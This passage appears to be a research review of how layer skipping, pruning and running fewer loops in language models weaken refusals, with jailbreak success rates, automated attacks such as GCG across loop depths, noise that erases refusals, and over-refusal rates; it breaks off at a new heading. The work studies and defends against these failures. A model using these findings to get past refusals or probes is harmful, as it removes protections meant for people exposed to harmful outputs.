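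A looping answer may still contain something useful. On school maths problems, DiffSkip looped 94.9% of the time but got 63.3% of the answers right, presumably because it solved the problem before it started looping. It may likewise have answered or refused a harmful request before the repetition began. WildGuard, the judge, labelled the whole text, so hundreds of repeated tokens after a refusal could affect the label.

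Li and Harris also tested two methods that permanently reduce Llama 3 8B from 32 layers to 24. ShortGPT deletes the layers that change the model's state least, and LaCo merges later layers into earlier ones. On plain HarmBench requests, the harmful-response rate was 70.4% with ShortGPT and 20.8% with LaCo. On XSTest, the false refusal rate was 76.8% with ShortGPT and 46.4% with LaCo.

These figures probably reflect how the judge scored broken answers more than how safe the models were. Both models solved fewer than 3% of the maths problems, and 97.9% of ShortGPT's WildJailbreak answers looped, as did 88.5% of LaCo's. A model this badly damaged is unlikely to have given usable harmful instructions in 70% of cases or actually refused 77% of harmless questions. Scoring only the coherent answers would better show how removing layers affected refusals.

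The LaCo model may also have been a poor example of the method. In their FlexiDepth experiments, Luo, Wang and Yan used LaCo to remove eight layers from the same backbone, and the resulting model scored 65.6% on MMLU, compared with 33.9% for the version that Li and Harris tested. The two papers report similar scores for ShortGPT, 30.7% and 30.3%.

### Rises that may have other causes

Router-Tuning could have been a cleaner test of missing layers, because it has no adapters. He, Ge and colleagues (2024), in *Router-Tuning*, train only the routers, which make up less than 0.01% of the parameters, and a token that skips a component simply keeps its state. The routers can control whole layers, attention alone or feed-forward networks alone. Li and Harris tested all three versions on Qwen2.5 7B:

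| | Full depth | Whole layers | Attention | Feed-forward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers, WildJailbreak | 52.1% | 72.9% | 67.7% | 69.8% |
| Harmful answers, plain HarmBench | 4.4% | 81.1% | 34.6% | 42.1% |
| False refusals, XSTest | 4.0% | 1.6% | 1.6% | 10.8% |

The rise on plain requests is far larger than with FlexiDepth. However, the computation measurements suggest that these models may have skipped very little. On WildJailbreak, the feed-forward version's answers averaged 636 tokens, compared with 635 for full-depth Qwen, but needed 1.8% more computation. On maths problems, the whole-layer version wrote 6% more tokens and needed 7% more computation.

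One possible explanation is that the software computed the skipped parts and then discarded the results, in which case skipping could still have caused the harmful answers. Another is that nearly everything ran and something else had changed the model. He and colleagues note that Router-Tuning can be combined with LoRA, which fine-tunes a model through small added matrices, and this fine-tuning could weaken refusals by itself.

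The second explanation seems more likely. Two of the versions scored about six points higher than full-depth Qwen on HellaSwag, a common-sense test. Fine-tuning could improve a model this much, but skipping layers alone normally would not. When He and colleagues skipped whole layers in Llama 3 8B, its HellaSwag score fell from 82.1% to about 63%.

Li and Harris also include two methods that save computation by shortening the model's reasoning rather than skipping layers. One of them, *ARM* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2025), trains a model to choose between a direct answer, a short explanation, program code and a long chain of reasoning. On StrongREJECT, the harmful-response rate rose from 38.7% for the original model to 89.8% for ARM. But the original was the base version of Qwen2.5 3B, which hadn't been through safety training, and ARM's training rewards correct answers to reasoning questions.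 The training may simply have made the model better at answering any prompt. A comparison with the instruction-tuned version, which Wu and colleagues also used as a backbone, would be more relevant to refusals.

*Plan and Budget* (Lin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) changes only the prompting, not the layer depth. A small model splits the question into sub-questions and gives each a limited number of tokens. With Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, this raised the harmful-response rate on StrongREJECT from 1.6% to 21.3%. The sub-questions might look less harmful than the original request, or the instruction to work through them might override the model's tendency to refuse.

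### Restoring the layers during the prompt or the answer

The best evidence that skipping itself weakens refusals comes from an experiment in which Li and Harris made FlexiDepth run the layers it normally skips, during prefill, decoding, or both.

| Layers restored during | Harmful answers, WildJailbreak | Harmful answers, plain HarmBench | False refusals, XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither phase | 41.7% | 11.9% | 12.0% |
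| Prefill | 9.6% | 5.0% | 27.6% |
| Decoding | 36.4% | 13.2% | 4.8% |
| Both phases | 7.6% | 5.0% | 7.2% |

The WildJailbreak figures don't all seem to come from the same set of prompts. The original 41.7% fits 96 prompts, while the other three figures fit 250 and can't come from 96. Restoring prefill and restoring decoding can still be compared directly. Out of 250 prompts, restoring prefill left 24 harmful answers and restoring decoding left 91, a difference far too large to be chance. The plain HarmBench results, which all fit 159 prompts, show a difference in the same direction.

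Prefill probably matters so much because a full-depth prefill uses the deep layers to produce the first word of the answer. It also computes the prompt's keys and values at full depth, and the model uses these to generate every later word.

Decoding also affects false refusals. Restoring prefill alone produced 69 false refusals on XSTest, and restoring both phases produced 18. The model processes the prompt identically in both settings, so with greedy decoding its two answers to the same prompt must begin with the same token. The 51 additional refusals therefore developed after the first token. Perhaps an opening such as "I" could lead to either help or a refusal, and skipping layers during decoding favoured the refusal.

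With both phases restored, FlexiDepth behaved much like the original model. It gave 8 harmful answers to the plain HarmBench requests, compared with 6 for the original, and 18 false refusals on XSTest, compared with 11. Some difference is unsurprising, because FlexiDepth multiplies the feed-forward output of each executed layer by the router's score, which is below 1. The frozen weights could evidently still produce the refusals, and the skipping path had prevented them.

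Restoring a layer also removes the adapter that replaced it, so this doesn't separate the effect of the missing layers from that of the adapters. The adapters were trained on general dialogues, so they may imitate the layers well enough for ordinary text but not for jailbreaks. Testing FlexiDepth without adapters wouldn't help much, because Luo and colleagues found that it then kept only 28.1% of the original benchmark performance. A more useful test would keep the same skipping pattern and train the adapters on harmful requests paired with the full model's refusals.

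Some newer systems, including DREX, run the whole prompt at full depth. *AVERT* (Zheng, Xie and colleagues, 2026) also runs every layer for the first two positions of the answer and begins skipping at the third. This should protect the opening words of a refusal better than FlexiDepth does, although FlexiDepth's 27.6% false refusal rate suggests that this protection could have a drawback.

AVERT's effect on safety is unknown because Zheng and colleagues measured only answer quality, instruction following, maths and efficiency. AVERT also fine-tunes the backbone with LoRA on 51,564 examples of everyday instructions, so its refusals could change even when the model runs at full depth. It also leaves the gaps in the KV cache unfilled, which poses the same risk to refusals as masking.

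### Why the number of layers doesn't predict safety

Running more layers doesn't always make the model safer. With every skipped layer restored during decoding, the number of harmful answers to plain HarmBench requests went from 19 to 21. Restoring the layers during prefill reduced the number to 8.

Li and Harris then restored one layer at a time, from layer 17 to layer 32, and left FlexiDepth's other choices unchanged. On a set of WildJailbreak prompts, the results varied widely:

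| Layer restored | Phase | Harmful-response rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 50.0% |
| 18 | Prefill | 21.9% |
| 18 | Decoding | 50.0% |
| 18 | Both | 21.9% |
| 20 | Prefill | 21.9% |
| 23 | Prefill | 46.9% |
| 32 | Prefill | 50.0% |

These percentages are consistent with a test of only 32 prompts, in which restoring layer 18 or 20 during prefill reduced the number of harmful answers from 16 to 7, while restoring layer 23 changed it by one. If nine answers became safe and none became harmful, the probability of a result this one-sided by chance would be 2 × (1/2)⁹, or about 0.4%. The evidence would be weaker if some safe answers also became harmful. Li and Harris made 48 comparisons, across 16 layers and three settings, so a few striking results could be luck. Layers 18 and 20 are good candidates for further tests, but 32 prompts are too few to rank the layers reliably.

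The interventions may also have affected different numbers of tokens, because restoring a layer changes the computation only for tokens that would have skipped it. Luo and colleagues found that FlexiDepth uses the middle layers of its routed range least and the final layers much more. If nearly all prompt tokens already ran layer 32, restoring it would change little, even if the layer was important. Counting the tokens each intervention affected would make the comparison fairer.

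To see what the later layers contribute, Li and Harris trained a probe at each layer to distinguish harmful from harmless prompts. The layer 16 probe reached an AUROC of 0.946, meaning that it scored a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one 94.6% of the time. FlexiDepth always runs the first 16 layers unchanged, so this information is present before any skipping begins. For 62 of 200 harmful prompts, the model gave a harmful answer even though the layer 20 probe still classified the prompt as harmful.

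Changing a single later decision to run or skip a layer could reverse the outcome. In one case, the model refused to write a fake news report when it ran layer 21 on the prompt, but wrote the report when it skipped that layer. In another, running layer 20 instead of skipping it turned a harmful answer into a refusal. The probe at layer 16 had scored both prompts as clearly harmful.

Such reversals were rare. According to both judges, skipping one layer turned a refusal into a harmful answer in 6 prompt-and-layer combinations and left 170 other refusals unchanged. Restoring one layer produced a refusal in one combination. A refusal by this model therefore usually persists when any single later layer is skipped. FlexiDepth can disrupt refusals more because it may skip several layers for many tokens at once.

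Together, the results from the probe and the restored layers fit the prediction that a model can still recognise harm while losing some of its ability to refuse. FlexiDepth kept most of its general ability in these tests, though its score fell from 70.4% to 65.7% on maths problems and from 67.0% to 65.5% on MMLU. It also kept most of its refusals when there was no jailbreak, which suggests that the later layers matter most when a jailbreak makes refusing harder.

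### How SafeDepth chooses what to run

SafeDepth leaves the original weights frozen and can skip any of the 32 layers of Llama 3 8B. When a token skips a layer, SafeDepth still computes that token's keys and values for the layer, so later tokens can attend to it.

The adapters train first, so the router has a workable way to skip layers before it makes any decisions. The router and adapters then train together on Tulu v2 to save computation while staying close to the full model's predictions. The router receives information about whether the model is in prefill or decoding, so it can treat the prompt and answer differently, as the restoration experiments suggest it should.

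Up to this point, nothing in the training specifically rewards safe answers. Li and Harris therefore add a refinement stage with harmful and harmless requests from WildJailbreak's training set, along with maths problems. When the current path produces a harmful answer, the procedure looks for a better one:

1. It changes the decision at one layer for all prompt tokens, from run to skip or from skip to run, and generates the complete answer again.
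2. If the new answer is safe, it returns to the original path and tries changing that layer for one token at a time.
3. If no single change is enough, it tests a limited number of combinations and keeps successful ones as groups.
4. It trains the router to prefer the changes that worked, while harmless requests help to prevent new false refusals.
5. It generates new answers with the updated router and repeats the search.

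The change must produce a complete, coherent answer as well as a safe one, so the router can't succeed by making the model babble. For each request, the main part of the refinement loss is

$$-\log\frac{\sum_{G\in P}\exp S(G)}{\sum_{G\in C}\exp S(G)}$$

$C$ contains every change that the procedure tested, $P$ contains those that worked, and $S(G)$ is the router's score for a change $G$. Suppose the procedure tested four changes, only one worked, and the router scored all four equally. The fraction is then 1/4 and the loss is about 1.39. If training raises the fraction to 0.9, the loss falls to about 0.11.

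Refinement changes only the router. Once the model is in use, it follows the learned path without a judge or repeated answers, so the compute-heavy search happens only in training.

A path that skips some layers can be safer than one that runs them all. In one published example, SafeDepth refused a request disguised as crime fiction, while the full-depth model complied. SafeDepth skipped layer 8 for one prompt token and layer 11 for another, both within the band that *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models* identified as important in this model. One example can't show that skipping those layers caused the refusal, but it does show that the model can refuse without running every prompt token through the whole band.

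### What SafeDepth gains and loses

SafeDepth reduced the harmful-response rate from FlexiDepth's 55.4% to 25.3% on HarmBench's human-written jailbreaks, and from 41.0% to 21.0% on the JailbreakBench attacks. These gains are the most convincing because the sets are fairly large and the refinement stage used other prompts. False refusals on XSTest also fell, from 12.0% to 4.0%, so SafeDepth did not improve merely by refusing more.

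The gain on WildJailbreak is less certain. SafeDepth gave 29 harmful answers to 96 requests, compared with 40 for FlexiDepth and 30 for DiffSkip. If the results came from separate samples, chance could explain the difference between 29 and 40. Comparing the models prompt by prompt could be more sensitive, but it would require the result for each prompt.

Li and Harris also tried leaving out parts of SafeDepth:

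| Version | Harmful answers, WildJailbreak | False refusals, XSTest | Maths accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 30.2% | 4.0% | 66.6% |
| Without safety refinement | 46.8% | 15.2% | 67.8% |
| Without adapters | 39.2% | 16.4% | 4.0% |
| Without retained keys and values | 68.8% | 66.0% | 0.8% |

The refinement stage reduced false refusals on XSTest from 38 to 10 out of 250. Its effect on harmful answers is harder to measure because the 46.8% rate appears to come from 250 WildJailbreak prompts and the 30.2% rate from 96. Part of the difference may therefore reflect the choice of prompts. FlexiDepth's rate, for example, was 41.7% on the 96 prompts and 50.0% on the 32 used for the single-layer tests.

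Removing the keys and values did the most harm, but it also destroyed the model's ability to solve maths problems. The result is therefore little evidence that missing keys and values affect refusals more than other behaviour. In tests by Luo and colleagues, the same change did less damage to FlexiDepth, reducing its maths accuracy from 65.7% to 36.6%. A safety test of that version would be more informative because the model could still solve some of the problems.

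SafeDepth remains much less safe than the full-depth model under jailbreaks. Its harmful-response rate is more than three times the full model's on WildJailbreak, nearly three times on the HarmBench jailbreaks and almost five times on the JailbreakBench attacks. On plain requests, it comes close to the full model, with a rate of 5.7% on HarmBench compared with 3.8%. SafeDepth's percentages for HarmBench and StrongREJECT don't correspond to whole numbers of answers in the test sets used for the other models, so small differences there are hard to interpret.

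SafeDepth also loses more general knowledge than FlexiDepth, scoring 58.8% on MMLU compared with 65.5% for FlexiDepth and 67.0% at full depth. One likely reason is that SafeDepth can skip early layers. Luo and colleagues kept FlexiDepth's routers out of the first half of the layers because skipping there had reduced performance in earlier work. But SafeDepth scored higher than FlexiDepth on both programming tests and slightly higher on maths.

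Nor does SafeDepth always save computation. On maths problems, it used 29.7% less than the full model, partly because its answers were 13% shorter. On harmful WildJailbreak requests, it used 35% more:

| Model | Average answer, in tokens | Computation, in trillions of operations |
|---|---|---|
| Full depth | 123 | 3.97 |
| SafeDepth | 252 | 5.34 |
| FlexiDepth | 358 | 7.07 |
| DiffSkip | 1,022 | 14.05 |

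The extra length outweighs the saving on each token. Even if all four of FlexiDepth's looping answers ran to the limit, they could explain at most 43 of its 235 additional tokens per answer. The rest would roughly be explained if the 32 additional harmful answers were each about 580 tokens longer than the refusals they replaced. DiffSkip's extra computation is simpler to explain, since it hardly ever stopped before the limit.

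Low compute use on harmful prompts is therefore partly a sign that the model refuses. Operators benefit much more from savings on ordinary requests, which make up most of the traffic. Speed tests should report results for harmful and ordinary prompts separately, or a model could appear inefficient because it refuses less.

### Other safety tests

There seem to be no other published tests of refusals in models that skip layers token by token. More tests would be useful, especially on larger models and under attacks designed for the router. Layer skipping is also becoming easier to deploy. Earlier releases such as FlexiDepth needed specialised code, but Da and colleagues built vSkipper to work with modern serving software.

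The closest comparison is a form of pruning that chooses which parts of a model to leave out for each input. *Alignment-Constrained Dynamic Pruning for LLMs* (2025) describes a system that runs a quick check on the prompt and compares the model's activity with patterns from harmful and harmless requests. If the prompt looks adversarial, the system protects the parts that matter most for refusing from being pruned.

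With 30% pruning, versions of Llama 2 7B, Qwen2.5 14B and Gemma 3 12B refused more WildJailbreak prompts under this method than under ordinary input-dependent pruning. For the same amount of computation, the refusal rate was up to 50% higher. Like the SafeDepth results, these findings support the idea that what a model skips matters as well as how much. But the method protects a model only if it first recognises the attack, so a jailbreak that passes the initial check would reach a model without the extra safeguards.

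## Tests of models that run fewer loops

FlexiDepth and Balcony add trained parts to a model, so a change in refusals may come from those parts rather than from the missing layers. Looped models avoid this problem because their weights are the same at every depth, and the operator changes only how many times the model applies them.

*Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the paper released with Ouro, reports tests of the model with one to eight loops on HEx-PHI, a set of 330 harmful requests in 11 categories. GPT-4o scored each answer from 1 to 5, and answers that scored 5 counted as harmful. Harmfulness fell as the number of loops rose, even beyond the four loops used in training. At four loops, the Thinking versions of Ouro, which have had extra reasoning training, gave harmful answers to three requests (0.9%) for the 1.4B model and one (0.3%)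 for the 2.6B model.

Some of the safety improvement beyond four loops may come from the model becoming less capable. The larger Thinking model's score on OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, fell from 76.4% at four loops to 39.3% at eight. Between one and four loops, however, ability and safety both rose, so declining ability can't explain the fall in harmful answers over that range.

Zhu and colleagues describe the exit threshold as a single setting that controls both how much computation the model uses and how strict it is about safety. They present this as an advantage, but it also means that an operator who lowers the threshold to save money makes the model less strict.

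### Accuracy and refusals at each depth

Azizi and colleagues measured what the operator loses. They tested Huginn and two sizes of Ouro, each in a base and a Thinking version. Their 260 harmful requests came from JailbreakBench, AdvBench and XSTest, and their 200 harmless ones from JailbreakBench and XSTest. The models answered with greedy decoding and a 512-token limit. The researchers measured ability with 120 school maths problems.

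With few loops, the models often repeat themselves, and a judge may label such text harmful even though nobody could use it. The researchers therefore discarded an answer if more than 25% of its three-word sequences had already appeared in it, or if more than 2% of its neighbouring word pairs were the same word twice. For example, two of the four three-word sequences in "the bank the bank the bank" are repeats, so at 50% it exceeds the first limit.

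These are the results for three of the Ouro models, with the safety figures calculated on the answers that passed the filter:

| Model | Loops | Answers to harmful requests kept | Harmful-response rate | Refusal gap, in points | Maths accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro-1.4B | 1 | 58.5% | 27.0% | 26.4 | 43.3% |
| | 2 | 88.1% | 23.6% | 56.5 | 70.0% |
| | 4 | 92.3% | 7.9% | 73.7 | 78.3% |
| Ouro-1.4B-Thinking | 1 | 37.7% | 62.2% | 13.3 | 30.8% |
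| | 2 | 99.2% | 20.5% | 64.4 | 69.2% |
| | 4 | 100% | 3.8% | 82.7 | 77.5% |
| Ouro-2.6B-Thinking | 1 | 96.2% | 34.4% | 46.3 | 51.7% |
| | 2 | 100% | 5.4% | 80.1 | 78.3% |
| | 4 | 100% | 3.5% | 83.4 | 80.0% |

For Ouro-1.4B-Thinking, halving the loops raised the number of harmful answers from 10 out of 260 to 53 out of 258. The 95% confidence intervals are 2–7% and 16–26%, so the increase is very unlikely to be due to chance. The harmful-response rate of Ouro-2.6B-Thinking barely changed at two loops but rose almost tenfold at one loop, where nearly all its answers were still coherent.

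Across all 260 requests, Ouro-1.4B-Thinking gave 61 coherent harmful answers at one loop and 53 at two, which is not a large difference. The percentages differ much more (62.2% at one loop and 20.5% at two) because the one-loop figure covers only the 98 answers that passed the filter. Ouro-1.4B gave more coherent harmful answers at two loops (54) than at one (41).

Huginn, as released, had little safety behaviour even at its full 32 loops. Only 34% of its answers to harmful requests passed the filter, and 45.5% of those were harmful. Azizi and colleagues therefore gave it ordinary safety training, which corrects only the output of the last loop. The harmful share fell to 3.1% at both 32 and 16 loops, 4.0% at eight and 19.4% at four. This version of Huginn could therefore run a quarter of its loops with almost no loss of safety. The smaller Ouro models could not do this even with half of their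 loops.

### Does refusal disappear before ability?

Azizi and colleagues still found a rise in harmful answers when they changed how they measured it. Some models spent all their tokens on reasoning and never reached an answer, so in one test the researchers capped the reasoning and made the model answer. In another, they cut the answers to each prompt to the same length at every depth, so that answers could not seem more harmful just because they were longer. At two or more loops, the refusal gaps from these tests and from ordinary generation differed by at most 3.5 points.

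Another measure needs no generated text or judge. It compares the probabilities the model gives to a refusal and to a sentence that begins to comply. Ouro-1.4B-Thinking gave compliance the higher probability for 40.5% of harmful prompts at full depth and 77.0% at one loop, while the figure for harmless prompts hardly changed. In Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, the measure showed no effect from running fewer loops.

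This measure is fairly crude. At full depth, Ouro-1.4B favoured the compliant sentence for 89.5% of harmful prompts, yet it refused 88.7% of them when it wrote its own answers. The lack of an effect in Ouro-2.6B-Thinking is therefore weak evidence against the increase that the judge found in harmful answers, and the positive results in the smaller models are only modest support.

Other checks changed the size of the effect more than its direction. With a larger version of the same judge, the harmful-response rate of Ouro-2.6B-Thinking at one loop was 20.4% instead of 34.4%. Cutting Ouro-1.4B-Thinking from four loops to two raised its rate threefold with sampling, from 6.8% to 21.0%, compared with fivefold with greedy decoding.

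It is less certain that the models lose refusals faster than ability. At one loop, Ouro-1.4B-Thinking kept 16% of its refusal gap and 40% of its maths accuracy, a difference of 24 percentage points (95% confidence interval 5 to 43). The other two models also kept less of their refusal gap than of their maths accuracy, but the confidence intervals for both differences include zero.

The comparison also depends on how ability is tested. At two loops, Ouro-1.4B-Thinking kept 89% of its accuracy on school maths and 78% of its refusal gap. Zhu and colleagues found larger losses on harder problems. By their scores, the same model at two loops kept 83% of its full-depth accuracy on OlympiadBench and 54% on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, where accuracy fell from 46.3% to 25.0%. An operator who needed the shortened model only for easy tasks might therefore have missed a problem that a test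 on competition maths would have revealed.

Even the school maths figure is imprecise. The model solved 93 of 120 problems at full depth and 83 at two loops. If these were separate samples, the true loss could be between zero and about 19 percentage points.

The models in these tests have 1.4 to 3.5 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards. The larger Thinking model kept more of its refusals than the smaller one, but a comparison of two sizes is weak evidence about how a model a hundred times larger would behave.

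### Harm is readable after one loop

Azizi and colleagues tested what the missing loops contribute by training a probe to detect harmful requests from the state after each loop. In three Ouro models, the probe's AUROC was between 0.960 and 0.982 after one loop, compared with 0.982 to 0.989 at full depth. The information that a request is harmful is therefore almost fully available after the first loop.

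Zhu and colleagues had suggested instead that Ouro-1.4B had trouble telling harmful questions from harmless ones. They plotted the model's states for 100 questions of each kind and found that the two groups moved apart as the number of loops rose. Most unsafe answers came from questions near the boundary between the groups. But the plots used principal component analysis, which shows only the directions in which the states vary most, and a probe can find a distinction along a direction that the plots leave out. Most likely, the distinction is present early and later loops make it larger.

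The refusal direction changes more. Azizi and colleagues calculated it after each loop from the prompts the model refused and those it answered. They then compared it with the full-depth direction using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles:

| Model | Similarity after one loop | Similarity after two loops | Refusal gap kept at one loop |
|---|---|---|---|
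| Ouro-1.4B | 0.41 | 0.80 | 36% |
| Ouro-1.4B-Thinking | 0.49 | 0.91 | 16% |
| Ouro-2.6B-Thinking | 0.84 | 0.97 | 56% |

They conclude that the shallow model encodes the information about harm, but not yet along the direction that produces a refusal. This explanation fits Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, whose direction settled earliest and which kept the most refusals. It fits the two smaller models less well, because the one with the lower similarity kept more of its refusal gap. It also doesn't explain part of the result at two loops, where Ouro-1.4B-Thinking gave five times as many harmful answers even though its direction was already close to its final position.

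Removing the direction from Ouro-1.4B at full depth gave stronger evidence that it matters. Refusals of harmful requests fell from 95% to 13%, and refusals of harmless ones from 15% to 5%. The effect was much smaller in the Thinking models, where refusals of harmful requests fell from 98% to 75% (1.4B) and from 95% to 89% (2.6B), so those models must have other ways of producing a refusal.

The researchers also tried strengthening the direction at one loop. In Ouro-1.4B-Thinking, refusals of harmful requests rose from 32% to 91% and refusals of harmless ones from 49% to 69%, so the refusal gap rose from −17 to 22 points. A random change of the same size raised the gap to −5, which suggests that almost a third of the improvement could have come from disturbing the state in any direction. In the other two models, strengthening the direction increased both kinds of refusal by similar amounts,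 so the gap barely changed.

Work on ordinary text prediction also suggests that the later loops have a specific role. In *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models*, Olszowiec, Tomaszewska and colleagues (2026) ran Ouro for six loops and measured how well each loop predicted the next token of the prompt. The Thinking models usually did best at the first or second loop and then got slightly worse. For 76–89% of the tokens in the models' own answers, the token Ouro ranked most likely after one loop was already the final one. A few tokens that change later can still make a large difference, because one of them may be the word that starts a refusal.

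### Removing layers from ordinary models

Azizi and colleagues tested whether any model stops refusing when it has less computation by removing layers from two ordinary models, Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. Large cuts ruined the models. For example, Qwen3 with only a quarter of its layers could no longer solve any maths problems. The researchers therefore also tried much smaller cuts.

| Qwen3-1.7B | Answers to harmful requests kept | Maths accuracy | Refusal gap, in points | Harmful-response rate |
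|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 28 layers | 99.6% | 73.3% | 75.0 | 8.9% |
| 1 layer removed | 98.1% | 63.3% | 73.1 | 9.8% |
| 2 layers removed | 35.0% | 45.8% | 67.0 | 14.3% |
| 4 layers removed | 14.2% | 5.8% | 44.3 | 27.0% |

With two layers removed, the model kept 89% of its refusal gap but only 62% of its maths accuracy, whereas Ouro kept more of its maths accuracy than of its refusal gap. The 95% confidence interval for the difference between the two percentages excludes zero. Qwen2.5 also kept more of its refusal gap than of its maths accuracy with one layer removed. The rise in the harmful-response rate further down the table is misleading, because the rate with four layers removed is based on 37 answers after filtering. Before filtering, that rate was 10.0%, compared with 8.8% for the complete model.

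This control shows that lost computation alone doesn't produce Ouro's pattern, but it doesn't establish that looping is the cause. Ouro learned during pretraining to predict the next token after every loop, so each loop is a trained exit, while Qwen's middle layers had no such training. FlexiDepth, which is built on an ordinary model, kept most of its maths accuracy while its harmful-response rate under jailbreaks rose several-fold. The pattern may depend on whether training has made the shortened model fluent, since a fluent model that no longer refuses can give usable harmful answers. A better control would be an ordinary chat model with trained exits and the same number of parameters as Ouro.

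### Jailbreaks at different depths

Azizi and colleagues combined fewer loops with three common jailbreak templates. For Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, the harmful-response rates on 100 requests were:

| | No template | Weakest template | Middle template | Strongest template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four loops | 8.0% | 11.0% | 29.8% | 71.7% |
| Two loops | 9.0% | 26.0% | 46.2% | 77.6% |

At one loop, the rate was 44.7% without a template and 83.0% with the strongest one.

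The results at two loops, half the full number, matter most in practice. On plain requests the model looked almost as safe as it did with all its loops, and it solved nearly as many maths problems. But the weakest template worked more than twice as often as it did with all the loops, and an operator who tested only plain requests would have missed this.

Automated attacks gave the opposite result. Wang, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe at One Loop, Risky at Another*, attacked the base versions of Ouro with GCG, PAIR and AutoDAN, which evolves readable jailbreak prompts through repeated selection and mutation. They designed attacks for each of the four depths and tested every attack at all four. Their averages over four sets of harmful requests were:

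| Loops | Ouro-1.4B, plain requests | Ouro-1.4B, attacks | Ouro-2.6B, plain requests | Ouro-2.6B, attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.9% | 29.9% | 41.1% | 48.1% |
| 2 | 39.3% | 48.9% | 21.7% | 70.2% |
| 3 | 26.9% | 61.8% | 29.6% | 72.9% |
| 4 | 24.4% | 61.1% | 28.3% | 71.5% |

The two groups' results on plain requests agree more than they first appear to. Wang and colleagues found that Ouro-1.4B was most harmful at two loops. Azizi and colleagues also found a peak at two loops, where the same model gave coherent harmful answers to 21% of all requests, compared with 16% at one loop and 7% at four. For Ouro-2.6B, both groups found that harmful answers were most common at one loop and least common at two. So even on plain requests, harmfulness doesn't fall with every added loop.

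The disagreement over attacks is harder to resolve. Weak answers probably explain much of the low success rate at one loop, where Ouro-1.4B scored only 41% on MMLU, compared with 67% at four loops. Wang and colleagues used a judge that does not count vague or very short answers as harmful, and they don't mention a filter for broken text. But at two loops, the model scored 60% on MMLU and wrote mostly coherent answers to plain requests, and attacks still succeeded less often than at four.

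The version of the model also seems to matter, since the template results above come from a Thinking model. When Azizi and colleagues tried the strongest template on the base Ouro-1.4B, it succeeded 70.1% of the time at full depth and at most 72.1% at any depth. A weaker template succeeded 14.6% of the time at full depth and at most 35.4% at any depth. Fewer loops may therefore help weak attacks, which a full-depth model would mostly refuse, but add little to attacks that already work.

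Automated attacks may also depend on computation in the later loops. That would fit the result for the early-exit version of Llama 3, where GCG worked best at full depth. But in both cases the shallowest model had also lost a lot of ability, so weak answers could explain both results too. Someone could test whether the later loops matter by applying the text filter to the attack answers and comparing only two, three and four loops.

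Switching between depths offers little protection. On Ouro-1.4B, GCG attacks made for the depth in use succeeded 74.1% of the time, and those made for another depth succeeded 54.6% of the time. An attacker who tried the attacks made for all four depths succeeded on 90.0% of requests. If a service changes the number of loops with the load, an attacker doesn't need to know the current setting.

### Disturbances inside the loop

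Olszowiec and colleagues tested eight looped models by adding random noise to the state at the start of the loop. An attacker could not realistically add this noise through a chat window, but the test shows how easily a refusal can be lost in the loop. Ouro receives the prompt once and then works only from its own state. With noise twice as large as that state, Ouro-1.4B still wrote fluently, but its refusal rate on safety-related requests fell from 73% to 25%.

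Of 73 answers that were no longer refusals, 12 followed the harmful request, 24 answered a harmless misreading of it, and 25 began to reason but never answered. Counting every lost refusal as a harmful answer would have made the damage look about six times as large.

Huginn was unaffected by noise fifty times the size of its state, because it reads the prompt again at every loop and learned to start from random states. But the released model refused only 7% of the requests even without noise, so the test provides little evidence about how well its refusals would withstand noise. The same design might help explain why the safety-trained Huginn kept refusing when run with as few as eight loops. This is a guess, because Olszowiec and colleagues did not generate answers with fewer loops.

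Models that reason in internal states can also be fragile when short, optimised strings are added to their prompts. *Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Latent Reasoning Models* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this on maths problems. CODI reasons in a few internal vectors instead of written steps, and five added tokens reduced its accuracy from 56.0% to 3.9%. Llama 3.2 1B, the model CODI is built on, was tested with written reasoning, and its accuracy fell less, from 40.7% to 25.3%. The tests did not include Ouro or Huginn, and they measured wrong answers, not whether the models stopped refusing harmful requests.

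### Exit gates and routing

Azizi and colleagues found that Ouro's exit gate runs about as many loops on harmful requests as on harmless ones, so it doesn't protect refusals by giving harmful requests more loops. At the setting that stops earliest, Ouro-1.4B-Thinking ran an average of 2.44 loops on harmful prompts and 2.40 on harmless ones. In all three models they tested, the difference never exceeded 0.06 of a loop. This is unsurprising, since the gate was trained only to predict whether another loop would improve next-token prediction.

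The paper concludes that the gate doesn't solve the problem, but its own results for Ouro-1.4B are more encouraging. Before filtering, the model's refusal gap was 71.2 points at full depth, 53.4 points with every token fixed at two loops, and 70.3 points with the gate, which used an average of about 1.85 loops. The gate kept nearly all of the refusal gap with less than half the computation. Perhaps it gave extra loops to the few tokens that determine a refusal, which an average over whole prompts would not reveal.

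The other models did not benefit this way. Ouro-1.4B-Thinking's gap fell from 82.3 to 72.1 points under the gate's earliest setting, and Ouro-2.6B-Thinking did slightly worse with the gate than with a fixed two loops.

A model can also run a different number of loops for each request. Azizi and colleagues first simulated an ideal rule that picked the best of the model's recorded answers at all four depths. On Ouro-1.4B, this rule reached a refusal gap of 89.6 points with an average of 1.52 loops, which is better than the full-depth model. But because the rule chose after the answers were recorded, part of its advantage is luck that no real system could reproduce.

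They then simulated a rule that could assign one depth to all harmful requests and another to all harmless ones, within a limit on the average number of loops. The rule did little better than a single depth for all requests, and sometimes did worse, so they concluded that routing by harmfulness does not work.

That conclusion depends heavily on the mixture of test prompts, of which 57% were harmful. If harmful requests get four loops and harmless ones two, the average on this mixture is 3.13 loops, which saves little. In an ordinary service, harmful requests are much rarer. If they make up 1% of traffic, the average is

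$$0.01 \times 4 + 0.99 \times 2 = 2.02$$

Ouro-1.4B-Thinking refused 87.3% of harmful requests at four loops and 6.2% of harmless ones at two. These results suggest that using four loops for harmful requests and two for harmless ones would give a refusal gap of 81.1 points, compared with 82.7 at full depth and 64.4 with two loops for all requests.

A real router would have to detect the harmful requests. A probe after the first loop separates plain harmful requests from harmless ones well, and a false alarm adds only two loops. Jailbreaks make detection harder, because an attacker could try to get past the probe as well as the refusal. Routing by harmfulness is still worth testing on realistic traffic before anyone rules it out.

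### Safety training at every depth

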